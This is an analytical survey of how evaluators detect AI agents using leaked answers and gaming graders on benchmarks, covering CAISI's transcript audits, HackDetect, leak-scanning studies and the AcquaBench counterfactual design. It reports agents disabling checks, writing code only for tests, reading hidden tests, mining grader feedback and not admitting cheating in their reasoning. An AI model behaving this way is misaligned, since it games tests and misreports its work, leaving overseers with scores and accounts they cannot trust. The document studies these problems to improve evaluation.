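In late 2025, CAISI searched its old evaluation transcripts for cheating, using a separate rubric for each benchmark. Each rubric listed the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore, and had an "other" category for anything new. Three models reviewed each transcript using the rubric, the attempt's score and the intended solution, such as the real software fix or a write-up of the challenge. They rated their confidence in each finding from 1 to 10. The published results include findings with an average rating of at least 5.

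Early versions flagged too much on purpose, and people then removed the false alarms and refined the rubric. CAISI found that the models had trouble judging hacking challenges, where a flag may be hidden almost anywhere, and became much more reliable once they knew the intended solution. Hamin and Edelman report these results:

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Type | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
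| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | Leak | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | Leak | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code only for the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed the server without using the specified vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

The highest rate, on CVE-Bench, does not come from leaked answers. The two SWE-bench rates correspond to two and five attempts out of 2,490, as five models each tried 498 tasks. CAISI also saw Claude Opus 4 read later commits, including one that changed tests related to its task. CAISI did not count these cases because the model never saw the fix, although a changed test can reveal what the grader expects.

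People confirmed every successful case, so the remaining errors are mostly leaks that the reviewer missed. CAISI did not publish the reviewer's recall, so the rates can only be read as lower bounds. The rates also exclude failed attempts to cheat, which were much more common. All 14 models checked for guessing tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded.

### Leaks that show only across many transcripts

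A reviewer that reads transcripts one at a time can miss a leak because each transcript looks normal on its own. If an agent's software contains the solutions, the transcript may show only that the agent wrote a correct program straight away, which could be skill. Skill is a less likely explanation when the agent does this on every difficult task, or when separate attempts contain the same unusual lines of code. A pattern across transcripts can also identify the source of a leak. An agent might open a test file once by accident, but Pilot did so in nearly every transcript, which suggested that its software was the cause.

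Stein and colleagues' Meerkat, which found the scaffold leaks on Terminal-Bench and HAL, looks for such patterns in two stages. It clusters similar transcripts, and an agent then searches the clusters for violations. The agent can compare related attempts and focus on suspicious clusters without reading every transcript. The result probably depends on the clustering, since a single leaked attempt would be easy to overlook in a large cluster of ordinary ones.

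*Insights Generator* (2026) instead has an agent test a specific hypothesis on the whole collection, for example that attempts which open a certain file pass more often. The agent calculates statistics for all the transcripts, examines 50 to 100 more closely, and repeats the comparison with different samples. It must quote the transcripts it relies on and may not generalise from fewer than 20. Even a strong pattern would only be a lead, because the file might belong to easier tasks.

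### How HackDetect connects a leak to a score

HackDetect, the audit method that Shao and colleagues published in July 2026, checks whether a shortcut actually earned credit. It requires the benchmark's rules, the transcript, the submitted work and the grader's record, and proceeds in five steps:

1. It establishes what the task was meant to test, what the agent was allowed to use and what should have stayed hidden.
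2. A filter picks out anything suspicious, such as a read of a private file. It deliberately selects too much and does not decide whether anything was wrong.
3. A judge model, GPT-5.5 by default, considers one suspicious item at a time. It decides whether the benchmark exposed something that could affect the score, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. The judge can open the saved files but can't run commands or go online.
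4. Validation checks confirm that every event, file and line the judge cited exists. A finding that the score is misleading needs support from the transcript, the submission and the grader's record, unless the fault lies entirely in the grader.
5. If there is a score for the same task without the shortcut, HackDetect subtracts it from the score with the shortcut to get the gap $G$. The judge does not estimate this number.

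Citation checks catch invented evidence, but the judge can still misread a real passage. In one SWE-bench Pro attempt, the filter flagged an agent for reading an environment variable in a harmless script it had written to check its work. The judge corrected the filter, but the attempt still counted as positive because the agent had also read the real fix and the hidden tests on the test machine.

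HackDetect covers more than leaked answers. Its five categories of exposure are public answers, hidden information, predictable patterns in how tasks were generated, feedback that reveals the target, and faults in the grading.

### The sorting network

In one task from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, the agent had to find a sorting network for 16 inputs with as few comparisons as possible. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts any set of inputs in order. Each comparison swaps the contents of two positions if they are out of order.

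The task's metadata identified a known 60-comparison network as the optimum, and the network's construction was already public, so Shao and colleagues classed the answer as exposed. The agent submitted that construction, and its transcript showed no search for a network of its own, so the judge decided the agent had used the exposed answer. The grader awarded the full score of 1.0. Because all three links were established, HackDetect marked the score as misleading.

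The score is clearly poor evidence that the agent can discover a sorting network, but the answer may not have leaked during the test. The published account does not describe the agent looking up the construction, and the model may have known it from training. On another benchmark, HackDetect's own validation treats answers recalled without tools as out of scope, which is hard to reconcile with its decision here. The audit also had no comparison run, so it could not calculate $G$.

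In another AutoLab task, the agent had to write a fast program for joining two tables, and a folder of test files contained the expected number of matches and a checksum. The agent wrote a real program without reading either value, so the audit recorded an exposure but did not mark the score as misleading.

### What HackDetect found in 2,385 transcripts

| Benchmark | Transcripts | Positive | Selection |
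|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 (67.0%) | Successful attempts only |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 (66.7%) | One record for each task |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 23 (21.7%) | Already suspicious |
| SWE-bench Pro | 130 | 14 (10.8%) | Already suspicious |
| FrontierSWE | 42 | 4 (9.5%) | |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 85 | 8 (9.4%) | Already suspicious |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 104 | 9 (8.7%) | |
| Terminal-Bench | 52 | 4 (7.7%) | Already suspicious |
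| WildClawBench | 105 | 6 (5.7%) | Already suspicious |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 5 (4.5%) | |
| Hy-BrowseComp Pro | 300 | 3 (1.0%) | Internal test suite |
| MLS-Bench Lite | 139 | 0 | |
| Four other internal suites | 681 | 0 | Internal test suites |

The two highest rates measure different things. On Frontier Science, a positive means the agent got credit through a shortcut, usually by finding the source paper and copying its solution. The 494 transcripts are only the successes among 960 attempts, so the rate across all attempts is 34%. The AutoLab figure counts every task with an exposure, including the table-joining task, where the agent did nothing wrong. Only 12 of the 24 AutoLab exposures involved public answers or hidden information. Most of the others were grading faults, such as timing a program repeatedly on the same input.

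For five benchmarks, Shao and colleagues audited only transcripts that already looked suspicious, and they warn that the rates from those audits don't apply to the whole benchmark. The 15 benchmarks aren't a random sample. They include public tests and internal suites, and several researchers work at Tencent, whose Hunyuan team took part in the study. The low rates on the internal suites may reflect better isolation or tasks that aren't online, but outsiders can't easily check this.

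The SWE-bench Pro result also shows how much a rate can depend on the test setup. Shao and colleagues generated their transcripts with Claude Opus 4.8 by default. Cursor found that this model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts. HackDetect's set of suspicious transcripts should have a higher rate, but its rate was only 10.8%. Either the agents had less access to the fixes, or the two audits used very different counting methods.

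HackDetect measured the gap in only five cases, and it ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. The largest gap came from an empty chapter summary that received full marks on WildClawBench. Another case was a constructed probe, and two came from the makers of another benchmark, EdgeBench. In one of those two, an agent made over 400 submissions and used the error feedback to work out the hidden targets, which produced a gap of 0.835.

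The smallest gap is on Frontier Science, where attempts that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. Shao and colleagues describe this gap as the effect of removing access to the answer. But the figures appear to compare attempts that copied with attempts that didn't, so other differences between the attempts may explain part of the gap.

### Grading leaks from 0 to 3

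*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, also from July 2026, grades each transcript on a single scale from 0 to 3, whereas HackDetect uses three separate questions. A 1 means the evidence is inconclusive, and a 3 means a clear leak affected whether the agent passed.

For example, a task from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, required the agent to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. The agent read the labels in the plotting code without running anything. A human reviewer gave this a 3.

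The researchers needed leaks to develop their scanners but found few in ordinary transcripts, so they planted some. Agents given the correct solution often ignored it and worked honestly, sometimes failing the task. Their transcripts may contain no sign of the leak, so a scanner's count is a poor measure of how many answers agents could have accessed.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded 1,081 new transcripts for leaks, and a grade of 2 or 3 counted as a flag. People checked 333 of the transcripts. This sample deliberately included many flagged ones, so the researchers weighted the results to represent the full set.

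| Scanner | Precision | Recall | Clean transcripts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 70% | 16% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | 42% | 5% |
| Higher of the two grades | 37% | 75% | 20% |
| Average of the two grades, rounded down | 64% | 39% | 4% |

Combining the scanners therefore slightly improved either recall or precision, but not both. The recall figures are uncertain because the checked transcripts contained only 62 real leaks. GPT-5.4's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. The human reviewers could also see the scanners' verdicts, which may have influenced them. Dubois and colleagues advise against showing reviewers such verdicts.

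Many false alarms came from misunderstanding the benchmark. The scanners flagged almost every CVE-Bench transcript, probably because looking for hidden information is part of the task. GPT-5.4 also gave a 3 to a tau2-bench customer-service conversation in which one side told the other an order number. The human reviewer and Sonnet gave it a 0.

### Why the precision figures are hard to compare

HackDetect appears far more precise. On 53 Frontier Science transcripts that people had labelled by hand, it found 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine derivations. That gives a precision of 94% and a recall of 76%. But most of those transcripts contained a leak, so few could be wrongly flagged. In the scanner study, the published error rates imply that only about 15% of transcripts contained a leak.

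Suppose HackDetect made errors at the same rates on 1,000 transcripts, 150 of them with leaks. It would correctly flag about 114 and wrongly flag about 142 of the other 850:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{114}{114 + 142} \approx 45\%.$$

This is close to GPT-5.4's 39%, so the two reviewers may be about equally good at telling leaks from honest work. The estimate is rough because it relies on only 12 genuine derivations. HackDetect did better elsewhere. It agreed with all 21 human labels on part of MLS-Bench and flagged none of the 820 transcripts from the five test suites at the bottom of the table. Precision measured on one benchmark can't be assumed for another, either for HackDetect or for the detector for explicit answers in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' medical study.

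The hand-labelled sample can also be used to correct a count. It contained 38 copied solutions for every 31 transcripts HackDetect flagged, so the 331 positives on Frontier Science would correspond to

$$331 \times \frac{38}{31} \approx 406.$$

That is 82% of the successes, compared with the reported 67%. The correction assumes that the 53 labelled transcripts are typical, and it doesn't account for the other kinds of shortcut in some of the 331.

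### How much work is left for people

CAISI had people confirm every successful case it reported. This keeps false alarms out of the count and takes little work when cases are rare, but it doesn't measure recall. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* recommends about 100 confirmed leaks for a good estimate of recall. If 10% of transcripts contain a leak, people would have to read around 1,000 to find that many. The researchers made 742 checks across four scanners, one for leaks and three for other flaws, and still found fewer than 100 leaks.

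Another option is to let the reviewer model decide which runs need human review, as *Agent in a Bottle* does. Its instructions to the judge say there is only "a small chance" that a run will need human review, which might make the judge less likely to request it.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* considers the objection that reviewing transcripts costs too much, and that the money might be better spent on more test runs. It replies that a reviewer reads each transcript only a few times, while the agent processes its growing history at every step. This is a good answer for leakage, because more runs with the same leak would only make the wrong score look more certain.

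### What a transcript may not show

An agent may use a leak without mentioning it. AISI found that models often did not discuss their cheating in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely produced any reasoning for the cheating action, and AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Asking the models afterwards was also unreliable, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The commands an agent ran and the pages it opened are therefore better evidence than its own account. They are less helpful when the answer appears among ordinary search results, because the transcript shows that the agent received the answer but not whether it affected the agent's response.

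Parts of the record may also be missing. HackDetect's rules require lower confidence when a tool's output is cut off or the log names a changed file without showing the change. Summaries may not be enough. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* cites an earlier study of BenchGuard, a tool for finding faults in benchmarks, in which adding full transcripts raised recall from 83.3% to 91.7% with one model on one benchmark. Results were inconsistent on another benchmark, where the tool had only summaries. Developers often keep their logs private to protect trade secrets, users' privacy or the test itself. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* suggests removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators restricted access.

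Answers recalled from training are especially hard to classify because the agent doesn't have to look anything up. In one CVE-Bench attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the secret key of a data-viewing program was known to be "Dtale" and used it to forge a login cookie. The key hadn't appeared in the prompt or in any tool output. Both scanners and the human reviewer gave this a 1, since it might be a memorised solution or knowledge that a good security researcher would have.

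## Testing whether a success depended on the leaked answer

A transcript records a single run, so it can show that the agent read the leaked answer but not what the agent would have done without it. To find that out, evaluators have to rerun the question with something changed. The result depends on what they change, because removing a leak usually removes other things too.

### Why reading the answer doesn't prove dependence

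*PBT-Bench* (2026) shows how agents can use an accidental leak without any visible gain. The benchmark covers property-based testing, in which a program checks that a general rule holds for many generated inputs. Its harness modified the code for each problem and sometimes left a backup of the original file. Agents could compare the two files to see what the harness had changed, and they read a backup in 383 of 4,800 attempts (8%).

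The researchers compared attempts by the same model at the same problem in 160 cases where the model had read the backup in only some attempts. Reading it had no detectable effect on the score (p = 0.31). A large benefit therefore seems unlikely, but agents may have opened the backups mainly when they were struggling, which could hide a real benefit. The researchers still removed the backups and repeated 672 attempts.

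What an agent writes about its own work is also weak evidence. Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, tested this with skills, which are instruction files that tell an agent how to approach a kind of task. They gave 12 models 300 logic problems with and without a skill, and counted an answer as dependent on the skill if it changed when they removed the file. About 34% of the 3,600 answers changed. They then checked whether four signs in a single run could identify these cases:

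| Sign that the agent used the skill | Runs flagged | Share of flagged runs that were dependent | Share of dependent runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent says it used the skill | 95% | 32% | 90% |
| The agent mentions the skill while working | 7% | 37% | 8% |
| The agent's reasoning resembles the skill | 49% | 31% | 45% |
| A judge model thinks the agent used it | 76% | 31% | 69% |

For every sign, close to 34% of the flagged runs depended on the skill, so a flagged run was about as likely as any other to do so. Transcripts are probably more informative about leaked answers, because an agent may copy an answer word for word but can only follow general advice. Even so, an agent that copied an answer might have succeeded without it.

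### Why blocking a source changes more than the leak

The obvious test is to remove the leak and rerun the question. Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, Cursor cut off access to the code history and most of the web, and Anthropic reran flagged BrowseComp problems with a longer blocklist.

Each of these measures can also remove legitimate material. Pang and colleagues block known hosts of benchmark data and screen the agent's search queries for words that identify a benchmark, so the agent may lose access to some pages and have to search differently. Switching search off removes all the legitimate evidence on the web along with any leaks.

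Losing even one harmless document can change a run. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) gave a small search agent 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. They deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the run after each deletion. They measured the effect by combining the quality of the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns.

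On this combined measure, the agent did worse without the document in 37% of cases, although only 7.5% of the documents contained the answer. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage naming Linda Lingle as that governor didn't mention a party, but the agent needed her name for its next search.

The 37% probably overstates how many documents the agent needed. Final answers were slightly better on average after a deletion, which suggests that many deletions led the agent to take a different path, sometimes a better one. Still, the experiment shows that accuracy can fall after a page is blocked, even if that page never contained the answer.

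*DataTrace* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents trace faults in data to their source. In one experiment, the harness replaced a piece of evidence with an access-restricted notice when the agent first reached it. The agent's diagnosis changed in only a modest share of cases. The researchers had not repeated any runs with the evidence left in place, so they couldn't separate the effect of hiding it from ordinary variation between runs. They suggest that replacing the evidence with a decoy would be a stronger test.

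*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes a similar standard for explaining failures. Anyone who blames a failure on something earlier in the run should restart the agent from a saved state with that item removed or replaced, and should normally run both the changed and unchanged versions more than once.

### The three conditions in AcquaBench

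AcquaBench replaces the leaked answer instead of removing its source. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, designed it to study what they call success provenance. They ask whether the information an agent was allowed to use was already enough for it to succeed, and whether anything it acquired during the test changed that. The agent attempts each question under three conditions:

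- CLEAN: the agent can reach only the information that the benchmark allows.
- GOLD: one source also states the correct answer.
- SHAM: the same source states a wrong answer in the same words.

The model, tools and grader stay the same across the CLEAN, GOLD and SHAM conditions. In one example, the question is "The screenplay for Alain Resnais' second film is who?" Under CLEAN, the agent wrongly named Resnais and two other people. For GOLD, Luo and Peng added a sentence to one document saying that Alain Robbe-Grillet wrote the screenplay, and the agent gave that answer in its second step. For SHAM, they used "Oldham County" in the sentence instead of his name, and the agent gave that as its answer.

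### GOLD minus CLEAN and GOLD minus SHAM

Let $Y_i^C$ be 1 if the agent gets question $i$ right under CLEAN and 0 if it gets it wrong, and define $Y_i^G$ and $Y_i^S$ in the same way for GOLD and SHAM. Over $n$ questions, the two main comparisons are

$$\Delta_{GC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i^G - Y_i^C\right), \qquad \Delta_{GS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i^G - Y_i^S\right).$$

GOLD minus CLEAN, $\Delta_{GC}$, is the rise in score when the correct answer becomes available. It corresponds to the gap $G$ that Shao and colleagues use, except that here the researchers planted the leak. GOLD minus SHAM, $\Delta_{GS}$, is the difference in score between having the correct answer in a source and a wrong answer in the same place.

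Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent answers 100 questions and gets 60 right under CLEAN, 75 under GOLD and 52 under SHAM. Then

$$\Delta_{GC} = \frac{75 - 60}{100} = 0.15, \qquad \Delta_{GS} = \frac{75 - 52}{100} = 0.23.$$

The planted answer raised the score by 15 points. SHAM helps to rule out other explanations for this gain. For example, the added sentence repeats words from the question, so it might have brought a useful document to the top of the search results. The SHAM sentence could then have helped the agent too, despite its wrong answer. If the agent had also scored 75 under SHAM, $\Delta_{GS}$ would be zero and there would be no sign that the correct answer itself had mattered.

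The 23-point gap between GOLD and SHAM combines a 15-point gain from the correct answer and an 8-point loss from the wrong one. A real leak of the correct answer would cause only the gain, so someone correcting a leaked score should subtract 15 points, not 23.

Luo and Peng also report the net rescue rate, which is the percentage of questions failed under CLEAN that the agent solved under GOLD, minus the percentage it solved under SHAM. If the agent failed 40 questions under CLEAN, then solved 20 of them under GOLD and 4 under SHAM, the net rescue rate would be 50% minus 10%, or 40 percentage points.

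### Results when one source gives the answer

Luo and Peng drew 150 questions from HotpotQA, excluding those with yes-or-no answers, and kept the 135 that a language model could turn into a short statement with a slot for the answer. Each question came with its usual Wikipedia paragraphs, including the evidence needed to answer it honestly. The wrong answers came from other questions and were similar in length to the correct answers and of the same broad type, such as a number or a name.

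The researchers tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, all three fairly small models from 2024. An answer counted as correct if it matched the stored answer or had a word-overlap score (F1) of at least 0.80. Each model attempted every question through four tools, for a total of 540 runs per condition.

| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD minus CLEAN | GOLD minus SHAM | Net rescue |
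|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 18.0 | 25.9 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 16.9 | 23.9 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 11.3 | 19.1 | 37.7 |

The headline result is that agents scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher in GOLD than in SHAM, which shows that their success depended on whether the planted answer was correct. But SHAM scores were 7 to 8 points below CLEAN, so harm from the wrong answer accounts for between 29% and 41% of that gap. The correct answer raised scores by 11.3 to 18.0 points over CLEAN. All these differences are statistically significant.

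In a further check with Llama and one tool, Luo and Peng made sure the planted sentences didn't stand out by style or length. Accuracy was 40.7% under CLEAN, 63.0% under GOLD and 38.5% under SHAM. The gap between GOLD and SHAM was therefore about 24 points, and nearly all of it was a gain over CLEAN.

The same check shows why a single rerun is weak evidence about an individual question. Of the 80 questions that Llama failed under CLEAN, it solved 35 under GOLD and 11 under SHAM. The planted answer was wrong in those 11 cases, so the agent must have succeeded some other way. If about as many GOLD successes happened the same way, nearly a third of them didn't depend on the planted answer. Luo and Peng therefore claim only an average effect over all the questions.

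### Four tools with one evidence store

The four tools represent different ways for an agent to get information, which Luo and Peng call surfaces:

- Document retrieval returns passages with titles.
- Tool calls return structured data records.
- Memory returns stored entries.
- Messages from a subagent return lines of a report attributed to that subagent.

All four search the same documents with BM25, a word-matching method, and return the same top five sources for the same query. They differ only in the name of the action and the layout of the results. The subagent runs this same search, so there is no second model that might misread or filter the evidence.

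| Surface | Llama-8B: GOLD minus CLEAN | GOLD minus SHAM | Qwen-14B: GOLD minus CLEAN | GOLD minus SHAM | Qwen-32B: GOLD minus CLEAN | GOLD minus SHAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | 17.8 | 22.2 | 15.6 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
| Tool calls | 14.8 | 29.6 | 18.5 | 28.1 | 11.1 | 23.0 |
| Memory | 20.7 | 28.9 | 20.7 | 27.4 | 17.0 | 22.2 |
| Subagent messages | 18.5 | 23.0 | 12.6 | 20.0 | 10.4 | 14.8 |

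GOLD was ahead of SHAM in all 12 combinations. For each model, the gap was larger with tool calls and memory than with documents and subagent messages. Perhaps the models are more likely to rely on a data record or a stored memory, but Luo and Peng report these figures only descriptively and did not test the differences between surfaces.

The four sets of results share the same questions, documents and planted sentences, so they are not independent tests. One especially convincing planted sentence can raise the GOLD score on all four. Agreement between the surfaces is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between four separate benchmarks.

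Luo and Peng estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of questions and recalculates the result. They keep each question's four surfaces together in every sample. If the four results for each question were identical, 540 runs would contain no more information than 135, and treating them as independent would make the margin of error half as large as it should be.

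### Leaks in a different form or split over two sources

Two smaller experiments, with Llama and the larger Qwen model, made the leak less direct:

| Type of leak | Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD minus CLEAN | GOLD minus SHAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in a different form, 38 questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.6% | 54.6% | 39.5% | −2.0 | 15.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 62.5% | 64.5% | −10.5 | −2.0 |
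| Answer split over two sources, 36 questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3% | 72.2% | 60.4% | 13.9 | 11.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 79.9% | 84.0% | 69.4% | 4.2 | 14.6 |

In the first experiment, the planted sentence gave the answer in another form, such as "Peachtree St." for "Peachtree Street", but the grader still compared the agent's answer with the original wording. An agent that copied "Peachtree St." would match one word out of two, for an F1 of 0.5, and fail. Copying the planted answer may be why Qwen scored 10.5 points lower with the leak than without it, so the lower score doesn't show that Qwen ignored the leak.

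GOLD minus SHAM can be misleading on its own, as Llama's result shows. Llama scored 15.1 points higher under GOLD than under SHAM, but no higher under GOLD than under CLEAN. The whole gap came from the wrong answers, which lowered its score by 17.1 points. Someone who saw only the 15.1-point difference could easily conclude that the leak had inflated the score.

In the second experiment, the agent had to combine two planted statements. In one question, it had to name the person a film was dedicated to. Under GOLD, one source said that the film was dedicated to "Key-fbbab9ed", and another said that this key stood for Sam Phillips. Under SHAM, the key stood for St. Vincent. Qwen combined the two GOLD statements and answered correctly, but it failed under CLEAN and SHAM.

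Both models responded to the split answer, but only Llama clearly scored higher because of it. Llama scored 11.8 points higher under GOLD than under SHAM, and Qwen scored 14.6 points higher. Both gaps were statistically significant. Llama scored slightly higher under SHAM than under CLEAN, so its gap reflects a real gain from the correct answer. About 10 of Qwen's 14.6 points came from scoring lower under SHAM than under CLEAN, and its 4.2-point gain under GOLD over CLEAN could be due to chance.

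### A detector that looks at one source at a time

Luo and Peng also tested whether a simple detector could spot these leaks from the transcript. Their score, called coloc, looks for a single source that contains both the question and the agent's answer:

$$\text{coloc} = \max_{s}\; r_q(s)\, r_a(s).$$

For each source $s$ that the agent saw, the detector computes $r_q(s)$, the share of the question's words that appear in $s$, and $r_a(s)$, the share of words in the agent's answer that appear in $s$. It multiplies the two shares and keeps the highest product across these sources.

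In the Resnais example, the GOLD document contained every word of the question and of the answer, so the score was $1 \times 1 = 1$. The run that ended in "Oldham County" also scored 1. The detector uses whatever answer the agent gave, so the score doesn't show whether a leaked answer was correct.

For the film dedication, the score was only 0.118. The formula gives this value for a source with both words of "Sam Phillips" but only 2 of the question's 17 words:

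$$\frac{2}{17} \times \frac{2}{2} = 0.118.$$

The source about the dedication repeats more of the question but doesn't contain the name, so its own score is zero. Neither source looks suspicious by itself.

Luo and Peng measured the detector by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success with a leak scores higher than a randomly chosen honest success, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. They counted a GOLD run as a success with a leak if the agent had seen the planted source and had failed the same question under CLEAN.

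| Model | AUROC, one source | AUROC, two sources |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.929 | 0.376 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.925 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.968 | 0.142 |

The detector worked well when one source gave away the answer, but with two sources it tended to score honest successes higher than leaked ones. For the larger Qwen model, the median score was 0.318 for successes with a leak and 0.600 for honest ones. An honest agent often finds a paragraph that contains both the answer and much of the question's wording, while the planted statements separated the answer from that wording.

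Reversing the rule, so that a low score is suspicious, would give an AUROC of 0.858 for that model. Luo and Peng decline to do this because they would be choosing the rule after seeing the result. The reversed rule would also fail badly on leaks from a single source, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which kind of leak to expect.

Luo and Peng built the leaks in a way that favoured both outcomes. The statements in the single-source test closely follow the question's wording, which is what the detector checks for. For the split leaks, they kept a question only if no single source scored above 0.25 on a similar measure. Llama succeeded with a split leak only 25 times, and Qwen only 12. The result shows that split leaks can escape a single-source detector, but not that such leaks are common.

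Other detectors probably have the same weakness. If the explicit-leak detector in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* checked each page separately, it could miss an agent that found the question on one page and an answer list on another.

Searching for the answer in what an agent read isn't enough to tell whether its success depended on a leak, because on a benchmark like HotpotQA, an agent that works honestly usually reads the answer too. In the check with matched writing style, a plain text match had an AUROC of 0.509, little better than guessing.

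### How a five-point lead disappeared

Under CLEAN, the larger Qwen model scored 5.0 points more than the smaller one, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Under GOLD, it scored 0.6 points less:

$$72.0 - 67.0 = 5.0, \qquad 83.3 - 83.9 = -0.6.$$

The smaller model gained 91 correct answers out of 540 and the larger one gained 61, partly because the smaller model had more failures to correct. If a planted answer turned the same share of each model's failures into successes, the gap between their scores would shrink by that share. At the larger model's rate of 40%, a 5-point gap would fall to 3.0 points, and at the smaller model's rate of 51% it would fall to 2.4. The rest of the change in the gap came from the difference between the two rates, which might be due to chance.

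The larger model still led by 4.3 points under SHAM, so extra text in the documents doesn't seem to have removed its lead. The lead disappeared only under GOLD, where the planted answer was correct. But this doesn't show that the smaller model is better with a leak, because the true difference under GOLD could plausibly be anywhere from 5.2 points in its favour to 4.1 points in favour of the larger model.

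Luo and Peng also calculated a corrected GOLD score by removing every success where the agent had seen the planted source and had failed the same question under CLEAN. The corrected scores were 66.3% for the smaller model and 70.7% for the larger one, which restored most of the larger model's lead. Both are slightly below the CLEAN scores because the agents failed some questions under GOLD that they had solved under CLEAN. The correction is a useful check on the method, but it is unnecessary in practice because anyone with a full set of CLEAN runs can report the CLEAN score.

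### How far the results apply

AcquaBench gives every question a leak that the agent can easily find, so it does not estimate how often leaks occur in ordinary benchmarks. If a similar leak affected only 5% of the questions, and those questions were typical, the smaller Qwen model's 16.9-point gain would shrink to about 0.8 points.

The effect might also be quite different for current agents. The tested models could see only the two most recent search results in full and had at most eight steps. A stronger agent might compare more sources and notice that the planted answer contradicts them, or it might solve most of the questions anyway, as Gemini Deep Research did in the medical tests. The larger Qwen model gained less from the leak than the smaller one, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

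All the questions come from one dataset, and the selection favoured short answers. The accepted answers averaged about 2.5 words, compared with 8.2 for the 15 rejected ones. An agent can copy a name in one step, but a leaked proof or software fix may still take work to apply.

The decoys could also be more realistic. "Oldham County" is a name of roughly the right length, but it can't be a screenwriter's. A careful agent would reject it and keep looking, whereas a plausible wrong name might deceive it. The harm under SHAM, and therefore the gap between GOLD and SHAM, depends partly on how plausible the decoys are.

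Comparing matched conditions also fails to reveal the effect of anything they share. An agent that memorised an answer in training can succeed under all three conditions, so AcquaBench doesn't count this as dependence on the planted source. That suits a test of leaks during the run, but similar comparisons can give wrong results in studies of memorisation.

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) look for memorised questions by comparing a model's accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on reworded versions. They use a separate set of unpublished questions to estimate how much rewording alone affects accuracy. When they trained four models on some of the questions, accuracy rose by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on reworded versions. The comparison would therefore reveal only about 6 points of the 25-point gain.

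### Applying the method to real leaks

On a benchmark with a fixed document collection, an evaluator could apply the same test to an existing leak by rerunning the question twice, once with the leaked answer removed and once with a wrong answer in its place. On the live web, the harness would have to change the page before passing it to the agent.

*When Failures Propagate* (2026) uses a related method to study how errors spread through a search. The researchers replace the correct answer in the retrieved documents with a wrong one and let the agent continue. The agent can then repeat the error or discover it and recover, which editing a finished transcript would not show.

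The method would be harder to use on software benchmarks. The wrong version would have to be a believable but faulty fix, and an agent that ran the project's tests might reject it. The score under SHAM would then partly measure how well the agent checks its work.

For questions with short answers, evaluators could also count how often the agent gives the planted wrong answer. This would be more direct evidence of copying than a difference between two scores, because an agent would be very unlikely to name Oldham County as a screenwriter unless it had read that answer somewhere. Luo and Peng's tables don't include this count.

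Running every question three times is expensive, so an evaluator might test only the successes that a transcript review flagged. The original run should not then serve as the GOLD condition, because the evaluator selected it for having succeeded, and some reruns would fail by chance even with the leak still in place. Fresh runs under all three conditions would avoid this bias.

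## Comparing benchmarks by how far leakage distorts their scores

Rerunning questions with a leak removed shows roughly how much the leak changed one agent's score on one benchmark. Someone choosing a benchmark may also want to know, for example, whether leaks distort scores more on coding tests than on web research tests. The published figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers used different agents, gave them different access and counted different things.

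### What has to stay the same

If the agent changes along with the benchmark, either could explain a difference in the results. The same model name can refer to different versions. Kapoor and colleagues, who built the HAL leaderboard, found that the hosting company Together AI had switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version without changing the service's name. The scaffold also affects scores. When Kapoor and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench with a scaffold based on Claude Code instead of their own, it did so much better that they declared the benchmark solved.

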